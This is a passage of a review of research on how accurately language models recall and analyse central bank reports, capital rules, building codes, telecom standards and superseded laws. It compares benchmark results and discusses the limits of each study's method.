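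Citations have a similar problem. When models were given the whole label, the highest citation F1 was 0.53 on factual questions and 0.46 on questions that need two sections. Labels often repeat a key fact in several sections, but only the passage used to write the question counts as a correct citation.

These flaws apply to every model and condition, so they don't easily explain why giving models the right passages instead of the whole label raised accuracy on factual questions by 23 to 30 percentage points. With the whole label, the best and worst of the ten models were only about six points apart on the same questions. An assessor using any of these models would have gained much more accuracy by finding the right passage first than by choosing a better model.

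## Accuracy on central bank reports and statements

Handling central bank documents takes three abilities that people often confuse: knowing the vocabulary, recalling what a particular report said, and analysing a report that somebody supplies. For example, a model asked what the Basel Committee recommended in 2013 has to rely on recall unless the user uploads the report for it to analyse. Researchers have tested vocabulary and analysis far more than recall.

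### Vocabulary

At the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and hosts the Basel Committee, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models the vocabulary directly. In *CB-LMs*, they retrained two small models, Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa. Both are encoder-only models, which people use to classify text rather than write it. The team hid random words in 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches and trained the models to fill them in from the surrounding words. They made three versions of each model, one trained on the papers, one on the speeches and one on both, for a total of six.

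They then listed 100 phrases that central bankers often use and removed a middle word from each, as in "Basel ___ on Banking Supervision" and "Capital ___ ratio". The retrained models filled in 90 of the 100 blanks correctly, compared with 60 for the original RoBERTa and 53 for the original BERT. Models retrained on both papers and speeches did best.

The gain was much smaller on a task that required some interpretation. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, issues a statement after each meeting. Experts had labelled 1,243 sentences from these statements as hawkish (leaning towards higher rates), dovish (leaning towards lower ones) or neutral. Gambacorta and colleagues trained each model on 80% of the sentences and tested it on the rest, using 30 different splits. The best retrained RoBERTa classified an average of about 84% of test sentences correctly, against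 81% for the original, a difference of seven or eight sentences in a test set of around 249. The retrained BERT models showed no clear improvement.

Filling in idioms is even weaker evidence of factual knowledge. Many documents contain the full name of the Basel Committee, but few repeat what banks are asked to do in any one of its reports. Facts are also harder to fill in from general familiarity with the language. In "the committee raised its policy rate by ___ basis points", both "25" and "50" sound natural, and only a model that has retained the particular decision can choose between them.

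General models were already overtaking the specialised ones in 2024. Gambacorta and colleagues also tested models on 237 summaries of news about US monetary policy, averaging 67 words. The retrained RoBERTa models, which had fewer labelled examples to learn from this time, classified 58–65% correctly. Without any training for the task, GPT-4 scored 80% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 81%. Today's leading models are much stronger than either, so vocabulary is unlikely to be what limits their accuracy. Some researchers still adapt models to central bank language for other reasons. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with LLM Speaking Fed's Dialect* (Oh, Shintani and Goshima, 2026) does so to produce economic forecasts traceable to particular elements of the Federal Reserve's communication.

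Training on financial text may also make a model less accurate on central bank text. The developer Dragon LLM took five general models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and trained them further on about two million examples, more than half of them financial. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), its staff Caillaut, Qader and colleagues report that all five then got more financial acronyms right. The largest, based on Llama, went from 47% to 52% in English. But on a test that uses FOMC text, the same model's score fell from 0.68 to 0.63, and the scores of two others hardly changed.

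Caillaut and colleagues also had three of the models answer questions from supplied financial documents. An LLM judge measured faithfulness, the share of claims in an answer that the document supports. After the training, faithfulness fell from 0.90 to 0.84 for Llama and from 0.87 to 0.82 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and stayed at 0.85 for a Qwen model. None of the three improved, even though 8% of the training examples were practice in answering from documents, which the developer had included partly to reduce hallucinations.

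Caillaut and colleagues suspect that the judge was at fault. In one case, the document gave two figures for a company's cash flow without showing which year each belonged to, so there was no way to tell which was right. The judge gave the retrained Llama 0.20 for answering with one figure and the original Llama 1.00 for answering with the other. The retrained models had learned to answer briefly, and the judge may have marked them down for it. They also made fewer claims that the judge counted as incorrect, although Caillaut and colleagues distrust the reference answers behind that count.

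The example shows that the judge was unreliable, although a developer has an interest in explaining away a bad result. When the team repeated the measurement with a standard toolkit and two other judges, faithfulness fell by one to four percentage points in all three models. The drop may be small, but there is no sign that learning financial language made the models more faithful to their sources.

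### Recall

Nobody seems to have published a closed-book test of what models remember from policy minutes, financial stability reports, or the reports of the Basel Committee and the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures. Researchers who use FOMC minutes usually give the model the text. For instance, Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2024) had several models identify the topics that the published minutes discuss.

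In *Teaching to the Test* (2025), a later study by the same group of Federal Reserve economists, Dunn, Meade and colleagues checked whether models categorise minutes less well when they can't have seen the text in training. Some did, which suggests that earlier exposure had helped those models. The study doesn't show whether any of them could recall what a given set of minutes contained.

The evidence is better for economic statistics, which are common in central bank reports. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times, without giving the model access to search, and averaged the answers. The table shows the root mean squared error in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

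| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Growth in industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model's figures for recent unemployment were almost exact. Unemployment changes slowly, so even imprecise recall of the period gives a number close to the truth. GDP growth can jump from one quarter to the next, and the model's figures followed recessions and recoveries but missed many of these jumps. Errors were larger for early decades, but Crane and colleagues caution against attributing this to a shortage of old text in the training data. The economy was also more volatile then, which alone would increase the errors of a model with imprecise recall.

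Statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP and then revise it, often several times. The model blended the first and revised figures even when asked for one of them. Crane and colleagues calculated which weighted average of the two came closest to its answers for 1980 to 2019. The revised figure had 59% of the weight when they asked for it, and the first estimate had 66% when they asked for that instead. A historian who asks what growth figure a central bank had in May 2008 could therefore get a number that no one published.

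Accuracy also fell near the end of the training data. For most of the four series, errors roughly doubled over the year before the model's cutoff in April 2024. Newspapers report a new figure at once, but books and academic papers discussing it take months or years to appear, so the model had probably seen less about the most recent quarters. The model was instructed always to give an answer, and it gave figures for quarters as late as 2027.

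The model was often right about the release dates of statistics, but sometimes wrong by a few days. Crane and colleagues tried different prompts, and those that produced fewer late dates produced more early ones. On a typical day, there was a good chance that the model would wrongly treat at least one of the main indicators as already published.

Newer models probably do better on all of this, but headline statistics are an easy case because newspapers and textbooks repeat them far more often than any sentence from a financial stability report. Precise recall of the unemployment rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can recall such a sentence. Errors on GDP, one of the most quoted numbers in economics, suggest that a model's recall of less quoted material is also poor.

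Models also have trouble identifying the document that a finding comes from. *EconCausal* (2025) includes a test with 68 papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates much of the research that central bank economists read. Each of 19 models received a description of what a paper studied and had to give its title, one of its authors and the journal that published it. Proprietary models got all three right 22.7% of the time on average, and open models 0.6%, with "I don't know" counted as a failure. Models that could identify the papers were not consistently better at giving the direction of the effect. A model may therefore give roughly the right conclusion from a report but be unable to identify which report the user should check.

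### Checking collateral at the Bundesbank

Giving a model the document removes most of its dependence on memory. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have a practical interest in how well this works because their staff read a lot of text. Much of it comes from the banks they oversee, so several of the studies below use those banks' documents rather than central banks' own publications.

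When the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, lends to a commercial bank, it takes securities as collateral and must check that each one is eligible. The information it needs is in the security's prospectus, which can be hundreds of pages long. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) automated a simplified version of this check with six criteria. For example, the security must be in euros, dollars, pounds or yen, and it must not rank below the issuer's other debts.

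The system used Llama 3.3 and Command-R, a 32-billion-parameter model from Cohere. For the simpler criteria, the model first extracted the relevant facts with a supporting quotation, then judged eligibility from those facts alone. An ordinary program combined the results with data about the issuer. Where an issuer had a base prospectus with its standard terms, the program also used human annotations of that document, which usually took precedence over the model's findings. The scores are therefore for a system that includes some human work.

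The test set had 285 annotated documents, of which about 71% were eligible. Command-R did slightly better than Llama. Of the documents Command-R accepted, 91% were eligible (precision), and it accepted 82% of all eligible documents (recall). Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 60% for an earlier system that needed hand-annotated training examples.

A document must pass all six criteria, so small errors on each one add up. Among eligible documents, the Command-R system judged each criterion correctly 89–98% of the time, but it wrongly rejected 18% of the documents. Hamotskyi and colleagues see this as a conservative bias that protects the central bank, since a person can review the rejected documents.

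A precision of 91% overstates the protection against ineligible documents, because a system that accepted every document would have a precision of 71%. The published figures imply that Command-R's system accepted between 13% and 20% of the ineligible documents. The range is wide because the reported accuracy is slightly inconsistent with the stated share of eligible documents. A central bank that reviewed only the rejections would miss all the ineligible documents that the system accepted.

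Both models did better on short prospectuses than on long ones, even though the long ones were well within the models' input limits. Models answering questions about US drug labels also did worse as the labels got longer.

### Questions about banks' disclosures

Economists at the Federal Reserve tested questions that require more judgement than looking up a currency, and compared people working with and without a model. Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of AI RAG tools for complex information extraction*, gave three financial analysts the public reports of nine large European banks and a set of questions about the banks' policies, commitments and exposures. The answer key came from a study of what banks are doing about climate change, for which another team had already answered these questions with several rounds of review.

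For each bank, the analysts answered a random half of the questions using only the documents and a text search. For the other half, they used a retrieval tool that passed the 20 most relevant passages to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they had to accept the model's first answer without opening the documents. At least two weeks later, they returned to this second half and could ask follow-up questions or check the documents.

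| How the analysts worked | Agreement with the key | Agreement on the hardest questions | Average minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 52.9% | 34.5% | 4.0 |
| First answer from the tool | 58.9% | 33.3% | 0.3 |
| Tool, with follow-up | 65.9% | 40.7% | 1.2 |

The time savings are large and fairly certain, but the gain in accuracy is less so. Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically significant, and the analysts had already seen the questions used in the last round, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. Most of the benefit was on easy questions, where agreement rose from 67% to 90%. The hardest questions often required an analyst to make a subjective judgement or to combine information from many parts of the documents, which 20 short passages may not cover.

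The analyst with the most experience of AI tools scored 33% unaided and 75% with the tool and follow-up. The analyst who knew the subject best scored slightly lower with the tool (67%) than without it (73%). Three people are far too few to generalise from, but the second result is a reason not to assume that a tool will help an expert.

Botti and colleagues also reported in early results that, for about 20% of the questions, the analysts had found an answer where the original team had recorded "unknown". Either the analysts had found something the team missed or the model had made the answer up. The early analysis left out these cases, which are the ones needed to show how often the tool answers when it should decline.

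### Rating the IMF's country reports

IMF staff review each member country's economy, usually once a year, and write up the results in an Article IV report. IMF economists had rated how well these reports covered the links between a country's financial system and its wider economy. Ganum and Atashbar (2026), in *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, gave the same reports one at a time to several GPT models, up to GPT-5, and compared the models' answers with the economists' ratings.

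On yes-or-no questions about the 2024 reports, such as whether a report used certain financial indicators, the more advanced models matched the economists 76–81% of the time. They scored 71–75% on ratings. For reports from 2022 and 2023, they scored 72–79% on yes-or-no questions and 44–74% on ratings. Ratings were scored leniently. An answer counted as correct if the model and the economist both rated the report highly or both did not, so a coin toss would score 50%.

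The models tended to give higher ratings than the economists, with less variation. Ganum and Atashbar improved accuracy considerably by adding examples of high and low ratings to the prompt, with the economists' reasons. The newer models also inflated ratings less than GPT-4o did, but the bias remained. Ganum and Atashbar suggest it may come from the training text, or from the later training that makes models helpful. The bias is a problem for a review meant to find reports with weak coverage, because inflated ratings let those reports pass.

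The models' stated confidence is not much help in finding errors. It averaged 81–88%, a little above their actual agreement with the economists, and was only slightly lower on open-ended questions, where they agreed less. Repeating a run gave the same yes-or-no answer 93% of the time and the same rating 83% of the time, so most of the disagreement with the economists was not random variation between runs.

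Ganum and Atashbar measure agreement with economists, who can be wrong or disagree with each other, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the ratings were mistaken. At that level of agreement, though, the IMF could not replace its reviewers with these models and expect the same results.

### Comparing prospectuses with capital rules

In a more recent BIS study, the model works more closely with regulators' own texts, because it has to read a rule and a contract side by side. Banks issue Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count towards their required capital. If a bank gets into serious trouble, it writes the bonds off or converts them into shares, and the investors bear the loss. Capital rules specify what the bond's terms must allow, and the prospectus sets out the actual terms.

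Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026), in *Supervisory screening with large language models*, had GPT-5.5 Pro compare the AT1 prospectuses of ten large European banks with the rules of the EU, the UK or Switzerland. Wherever the two texts differed, the model had to quote both and say whether the prospectus narrowed the rule, expanded it, omitted part of it, contradicted it or was ambiguous. In one example, the rule required a write-down without delay and in any case within a month. One prospectus kept the one-month limit but left out "without delay", and another did the reverse.

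Perez-Cruz and colleagues ran every comparison five times. After merging duplicates, they had 193 distinct differences, of which 45 appeared in all five runs, 34 in four and 56 in only one. An average run found about 112, so running each comparison only once would have missed about 80. The researchers kept the 79 differences that appeared in at least four runs as a list for experts to review.

The method was tested on two banks whose bonds had ended up in court, to see whether it finds differences that matter. Swiss rules required the terms of AT1 bonds to allow a full write-off at the latest before a bank receives public support. Credit Suisse's prospectus added a condition that the support had to improve the bank's capital adequacy, or be about to do so. The model flagged this condition in all five runs. In March 2023, the bank received emergency liquidity, and the Swiss regulator ordered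 it to write off AT1 bonds worth about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. The bondholders are still disputing whether the contract allowed this.

The other case was Yes Bank in India. Its 2013 bond made shareholders bear losses before bondholders, as the rules then required. The Reserve Bank of India dropped that requirement in 2015, and the bonds that Yes Bank issued in 2016 and 2017 followed the new rules. In the bank's 2020 rescue, holders of the later bonds lost everything, while the 2013 bond survived. When the model compared the bonds with the rules in force in 2020, it flagged the 2013 bond in all five runs and did not raise the same point about the later ones. It labelled the difference a contradiction, but a supervisor would be wrong to read that as a breach, because the bond complied fully with the rules when the bank issued it.

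Both disputes were in the news, so the model might have remembered them instead of finding the differences in the text. Perez-Cruz and colleagues removed names and dates before the test, but a model could still recognise a famous case. Their *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134* describes a stronger check. They put the names back and edited the prospectus to agree with the rule, then, in a separate test, edited the rule to agree with the prospectus. The model stopped reporting the difference each time. This is good evidence that it was reading the documents, and the same check would be useful in other studies that supply well-known texts.

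The result is encouraging, but it covers only two disputes, and the researchers knew in advance what the model ought to find. For the ten banks, no expert has yet established how many of the 79 differences are material or how many material ones the model missed. Agreement between runs can't establish this either, because a model may misread a clause the same way five times. Perez-Cruz and colleagues say that supervisors would first need to test the method on documents that experts have assessed independently. They also suggest using it to compare national capital rules with the Basel standards, which teams of peer reviewers do now. Those reviewers' published assessments could provide some of the expert assessments needed for that test.

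## Accuracy on technical standards and building codes

Engineers and architects check designs against technical standards and building codes. They usually need one value or condition, such as the width of an exit or the format of a signal, from a very long document, and a value that is nearly right is often useless. Researchers have tested models on Hong Kong's fire safety code, 3GPP's specifications for mobile networks and an ISO vocabulary.

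### What is particular to standards

Standards give words and abbreviations special meanings. In telecom specifications, HSS stands for Home Subscriber Server, but one model took it to mean "Home Security Solution" (Karapantelakis, Thakur and colleagues at Ericsson, *Using Large Language Models to Understand Telecom Standards*, 2024). Models may also confuse "shall" with "should", but none of the studies below tests this.

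Much of the content of technical standards is in tables. For *TeleTables*, Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,220 tables from 13 3GPP specifications. About 28% have headers on more than one level, 31% contain mathematical expressions, and 38% have footnotes that qualify the values. A model that reads the right cell but misses the footnote can give the wrong value.

Standards also often refer to each other. *The Revision Is the Evidence* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mapped 112 3GPP specifications and recorded 549,000 explicit cross-references for 121,000 clause versions. Some rules span generations of technology. For example, a 5G rule on how phones and networks count their security messages comes from a 4G specification.

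Each jurisdiction also has its own building code. The codes for Hong Kong, mainland China and South Korea all cover escape routes and fire-resisting walls, so a model can easily give a plausible requirement from the wrong code.

### Hong Kong's fire safety code

In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the Code of Practice for Fire Safety in Buildings 2011, which Hong Kong's Buildings Department publishes. GPT-5 drafted the questions. Two architects and a fire engineer, all practising in Hong Kong, reviewed and corrected them. The researchers kept a question only if both of its reviewers considered it valid, which left 400 multiple-choice questions and 100 open ones.

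When the prompt named the Hong Kong code, the proprietary models answered about 80–90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the open-weight models answered 66–79% correctly. Architects and fire engineers then rated answers to open-ended questions from five set-ups, without knowing which model had written them. Qiu and colleagues dropped 32 of the 100 questions because the raters disagreed so strongly about them.

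| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named (%) | Multiple choice, Hong Kong not named (%) | Open answers: accuracy rating | Open answers: clarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with thinking | 89.3 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without thinking | 88.5 | 85.8 | 61.9 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 57.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 67.2 |

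Raters chose a description for each answer, and each description carried a fixed score: 100 for fully accurate, 90 for a minor inaccuracy, 80 for citing a real but irrelevant clause, 60 for omitting critical information, 30 for made-up content and 0 for a fundamental misunderstanding. An accuracy rating of 65 is an average of these scores, not the percentage of answers that were right. The average would be 65 if half the answers were perfect and half contained made-up content, and 60 if every answer omitted something critical. According to Qiu and colleagues, most answers had major issues, which on this scale means a score of 80 or less.

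Every model got a higher rating for clarity than for accuracy. Llama and Apertus showed a similar pattern on European regulators' questions.

The ratings are somewhat uncertain. Raters agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of about 0.54, where 1 is perfect), and some became more sceptical once they knew that an AI had written the text. Even the Buildings Department may interpret a provision in different ways. Qiu and colleagues made the ratings more reliable by dropping the contested questions, but the results therefore provide little evidence about provisions on which experts disagree.

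The study capped each final answer at 512 tokens, not counting reasoning. This could have caused omissions, but it probably cut off few answers from GPT-4.1 or from Gemini without thinking, since question and answer together averaged under 300 tokens for both. The prompt also asked for a concise answer, which may have caused more omissions than the cap did.

The models are also fairly old. The newest ones the experts rated came out in late 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The highest multiple-choice score, 90%, belongs to a model that the paper calls Grok-4 but identifies as "grok-beta", so its version is unclear. Qiu and colleagues think the model may have searched the web, in which case its score doesn't measure memory.

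#### Leaving out the jurisdiction

Qiu and colleagues also tried the multiple-choice questions with a prompt that didn't mention Hong Kong. Scores fell in 12 of the 14 set-ups, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The average fall was only about 2.5 percentage points, and the largest was just over six.

Users may still need to name the jurisdiction, because some questions may have revealed it through local terms and many others probably have the same answer almost everywhere. In one published example, an office tenant wants to shorten the escape path by sending people through a locked storage room that contains paper and solvents. Three of the options keep this route and add signs, access control or a wider door. The fourth moves the route out of the storage room, and someone who has never read the Hong Kong code would choose it.

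The danger lies in questions where codes differ, such as the number of people above which a door must open outwards. The study doesn't report results for these questions separately. If they were a small share of the 400, a model that wasn't told the jurisdiction could get most of them wrong and lose only a few points overall.

#### Automatic scores

Qiu and colleagues also scored the open answers with four standard programs that measure how closely a text resembles a reference answer. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L mostly compare wording, while BERTScore uses a small language model to compare meaning. None of the four scores correlated significantly with the experts' accuracy ratings, though three correlated moderately with clarity (0.34 to 0.38). BERTScore gave every model between 84 and 86 out of 100, including a seven-billion-parameter model that had done worst on multiple choice.

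This is a problem for studies that rely on such scores. Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, used BERT-based scores to judge which search method finds the right passages of Canada's national building code. The Hong Kong result doesn't refute their findings, because it concerns grading answers rather than comparing passages. But BERT-based scores would still rate two clauses that differ only in a number as nearly identical.

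### Why multiple choice flatters a model

A model can get credit on a multiple-choice test by guessing. If it knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random among *n* options on the rest, its expected score *s* is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

If Claude guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, its 86% on the Hong Kong questions would correspond to knowing about 81% of the answers. But models rarely guess blindly. If Claude could always rule out two options and guessed between the other two, the same score would correspond to knowing 72%.

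Multiple-choice options also contain the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, providing a list of answers removed the extra difficulty of reverse questions. An architect with a question about a door has no such list. The format also prevents one of the most common errors, leaving out a necessary condition, because the correct option already includes every condition.

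Telecom researchers have tried both formats. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Chat3GPP*, combined a Llama 3 model with a search of 3GPP specifications. The system answered 78.7% of 1,514 multiple-choice questions correctly but only 54.3% of 58,627 open ones. A Llama model that other researchers had trained on telecom text scored 55% and 27%. Each format had its own set of questions, and a language model graded the open answers, so the format may not explain the whole difference. (Huang and colleagues also removed tables, figures and annexes from the documents, which put some answers out of reach in both formats.)

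*Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, which used 100 existing multiple-choice questions with the options removed. The questions covered specifications from 3GPP and O-RAN, an industry effort to make parts of mobile networks interchangeable. Among three small commercial models, GPT-5.4 Mini got 56% right, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 49% and Claude Haiku 4.5 47%. Three LLMs judged the answers, and any two of them agreed on at least 93% of the verdicts. The same models scored 90–98% on diagnosing network faults described in the prompt, so poor recall of the specifications seems to be a bigger problem than poor reasoning about networks.

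Neither Sengupta and colleagues nor the other studies retested the same models with the answer options restored, so the effect of the multiple-choice format on questions about standards is still unmeasured. It is probably large, but subtracting one study's open-ended score from another's multiple-choice score would not estimate it reliably.

### Answers about 3GPP specifications

Early results depended heavily on whether the model had the text. Karapantelakis and colleagues supplied passages from the specifications and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. The two best models, Falcon (180 billion parameters) and Ericsson's TeleRoBERTa (only 124 million), got 92–96% right. TeleRoBERTa answers by copying words from the passage, which suited this test because the answers appeared word for word in the text.

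The Ericsson team found that, besides misreading abbreviations, models often couldn't follow a reference to another document or locate a cell in a table. A model sometimes gave different answers when asked repeatedly whether a parameter was mandatory or optional. The team rewrote tables as sentences, spelled out abbreviations, added the documents that the specifications refer to and gave a small Llama 2 model some extra training. On a small set of difficult questions, the model's score rose from 56 to 64, about the same as a model almost twice its size scored without these changes.

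Most closed-book results come from TeleQnA, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions about telecom standards, research papers and vocabulary. *6G-Bench* (2026) recalls that GPT-4 originally scored 74% overall, with 87% on vocabulary but only 64% on the detailed specifications. TeleQnA is now one of several tests on a leaderboard run by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TelecomGPT-R1*, list recent scores, in percent:

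| Model | TeleQnA | TeleTables | 3GPP-TSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T OTel-LLM (telecom model) | 91.2 | 61.8 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 48.0 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4 | 43.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 37.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.3 | 29.0 | 52.0 |

General models do well on TeleQnA, but their scores may overstate how well they know the standards. The questions also cover research papers and vocabulary, and Wang and colleagues don't give a separate score for specifications, which were GPT-4's weak point. The questions have also been public for about three years, so some developers may have trained on them. In the 3GPP-TSG test, according to the GSMA, the model has to name the working group responsible for each excerpt from 3GPP documents, so the test doesn't measure whether the model knows what a rule requires.

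TeleTables, a set of 500 expert-checked multiple-choice questions about 3GPP tables, is closer to what an engineer looks up. Ezzakri and colleagues first gave 14 general open-weight models only the table number and the document title. Each model could answer 16 times, and its most frequent answer counted. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, still answered only 40.6% correctly. When the prompt included the table, the best score was 92.6% (Qwen3-32B) overall and 86.4% on the harder half of the questions, which require several steps or a calculation. The leaderboard scores for Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 are much closer to the results without the table, so these models presumably answered from memory too.

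Wang and colleagues trained their own model, TelecomGPT-R1, on about 105,000 telecom examples. They report an average of 89.6% over seven tests, compared with 86.0% for AT&T's model. However, they tested their own model on an easier version of TeleTables, and without that test the two models are practically tied at about 90%. Both did much better than the general models on 3GPP-TSG, which suggests that training on telecom material helps.

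While preparing this training data, Wang and colleagues also found that models given a correct answer could not always explain it. They gave strong general models, including GPT-5.4, questions about 3GPP working groups with the correct answers and asked for the reasoning. For about half the questions, no attempt passed the checks. The failures usually involved confused facts, such as which group owns a document. After the researchers supplied the missing facts, they obtained valid reasoning for every question.

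### Definitions in an ISO vocabulary

Ejaz and colleagues tested whether models can tell correct definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 from subtly false versions. After dropping entries that were too short to falsify, they had 4,618 true definitions. They made a false version of each, 2,678 by deleting a phrase and 1,940 by swapping words for related ones. They asked five models whether each definition was correct, running GPT-5.2 both with and without reasoning.

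| Model | True definitions accepted (%) | False definitions rejected (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 | 61.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 | 56.3 |

Most of the models rejected almost every definition, true or false. Opus was the exception and erred towards acceptance. Ejaz and colleagues had expected the models to recognise nearly all the true definitions and struggle with the false ones. The high figures in the middle column are much less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "incorrect" would reject every false definition and average 50%.

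Deleted phrases were harder to detect than swapped words. Opus rejected 83% of the definitions with swapped words but only 48% of those with a phrase missing. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of redundant elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Opus and GPT-5.2 with reasoning both accepted a version without those four words. GPT-5.2's explanation mentioned the failure of the primary element, so the model had supplied the missing condition itself without flagging the omission. A model that reviews a draft rule could overlook a missing condition in the same way.

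#### Did the prompt cause the rejections?

The prompt was "Is this technical definition correct?" and did not name the standard. A model could reasonably take this as a request to find fault, or compare the definition with a fuller one in a textbook. Many of the rejections would then show that the model applied a stricter test of correctness than the researchers did, not that it misunderstood the term.

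Ejaz and colleagues read the explanations for a sample of 50 wrongful rejections from each set-up. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 62% contained an accurate criticism, and the model was just too strict. For the other five set-ups, 86–98% of the explanations were wrong, often because the model had invented a fault. A stricter standard doesn't excuse invented faults, although a prompt that invites criticism may well encourage them. Ejaz and colleagues tried only one wording, so they can't show how much it mattered.

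Some of the false definitions are also debatable. The standard's definition of "conversational" refers to interaction "between the user and the system", and all the models accepted a version without that phrase. Many people would do the same. The results are therefore better evidence of how models review terminology unaided than of what they remember from ISO 24765. To test memory, one could name the standard and the term, then ask the model to choose between the true and false definitions.

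### Free and paywalled standards

None of the studies here isolates the effect of free access on accuracy. 3GPP publishes its specifications free of charge, whereas most ISO standards are behind a paywall, so models might be much more accurate on 3GPP texts. Comparing the results above can't confirm this, because the 3GPP tests cover the contents of tables and documents, while the ISO test requires a verdict on a definition.

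The TeleTables results show that models can be unreliable even on standards that anyone can download. Leading general models correctly answered fewer than half the questions about the tables in these standards. The format may be part of the reason, because 3GPP distributes its specifications as Word files on a file server, which a crawler built for web pages may miss. Even if a crawler collects the files, text extraction can garble the tables. Paywalled definitions, by contrast, can still reach a model through other texts that repeat them, and the ISO vocabulary is widely used in teaching.

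Ezzakri and colleagues came closest to an experiment on exposure. They further trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3GPP documents and tables, including tables that the test asks about but none of the test's questions. Its closed-book score rose from 26% to 58%, well above that of GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 17 times as large. So a small model can learn a good deal of this material if it is deliberately trained on the text. With the table in the prompt, the same model scored only 65%, while the best general models scored over 90%, so an engineer who has the right table would do better to give it to a strong general model.

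## Superseded versions and the date of the question

Giving a model the text of a rule helps only if it is the version in force on the date the question concerns. Regulators usually keep a rule's number when they amend it, so an answer can become wrong even though its citation still looks right. In the Norland example, the deadline for notifying the regulator under Rule 7.3 fell from ten business days to five on 1 January 2026. A compliance officer who asks in June 2026 usually wants the five-day limit, but one investigating a late notification from October 2025 needs the ten-day limit.

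### Does training favour old versions?

Training data may contain more text about an old rule than about its replacement, which could lead models to give the old rule too often. People have had years to copy, summarise and argue about the old version, while the new one starts with no such text. The training data might, for example, contain "ten business days" fifty times and "five" twice. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the studies below counts the old and new versions of a rule in training data and compares the counts with a model's answers.

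Some evidence from general web text fits the hypothesis. *Dated Data* (2024) found that web crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia pages, which can make a model's knowledge older than its official cutoff date suggests. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the data for the open model OLMo 2 (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026). The data runs to 2023, but 2008 was the most common year in its main web portion.

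Evidence from law is less favourable. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite provisions of Chinese statutes as they stood at 13 points between 2000 and 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022 and worse on older and newer ones. That peak is much later than we would expect if old versions had the advantage. But most of these models came out in 2024 or later, so the newest versions may still have been too rare in their training data.

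Models can also apply new law when they should apply old law. China replaced several statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021, but courts still apply the old statutes to many earlier events. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the facts of such cases and asked which provisions applied. The models scored above 70% when the court had applied the Civil Code and below 25% when it had applied the older law. They could identify which statute a provision came from 88–100% of the time, so they had learned the old law reasonably well. A hint to check which law applied raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, which means much of the problem was that the model hadn't taken the date into account.

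A famous new code attracts much more commentary than an amendment to a regulator's circular, so the hypothesis could be right about circulars even though it does poorly on the Chinese statutes. No hypothesis is needed for amendments made after a model's training ended, because the model can't have learned them.

### How much law changes

Akarajaradwong and colleagues, who built the Thai benchmark NitiBench+, also measured how quickly the law behind court decisions goes out of date. They compared the statute sections cited in 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had since changed or disappeared. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

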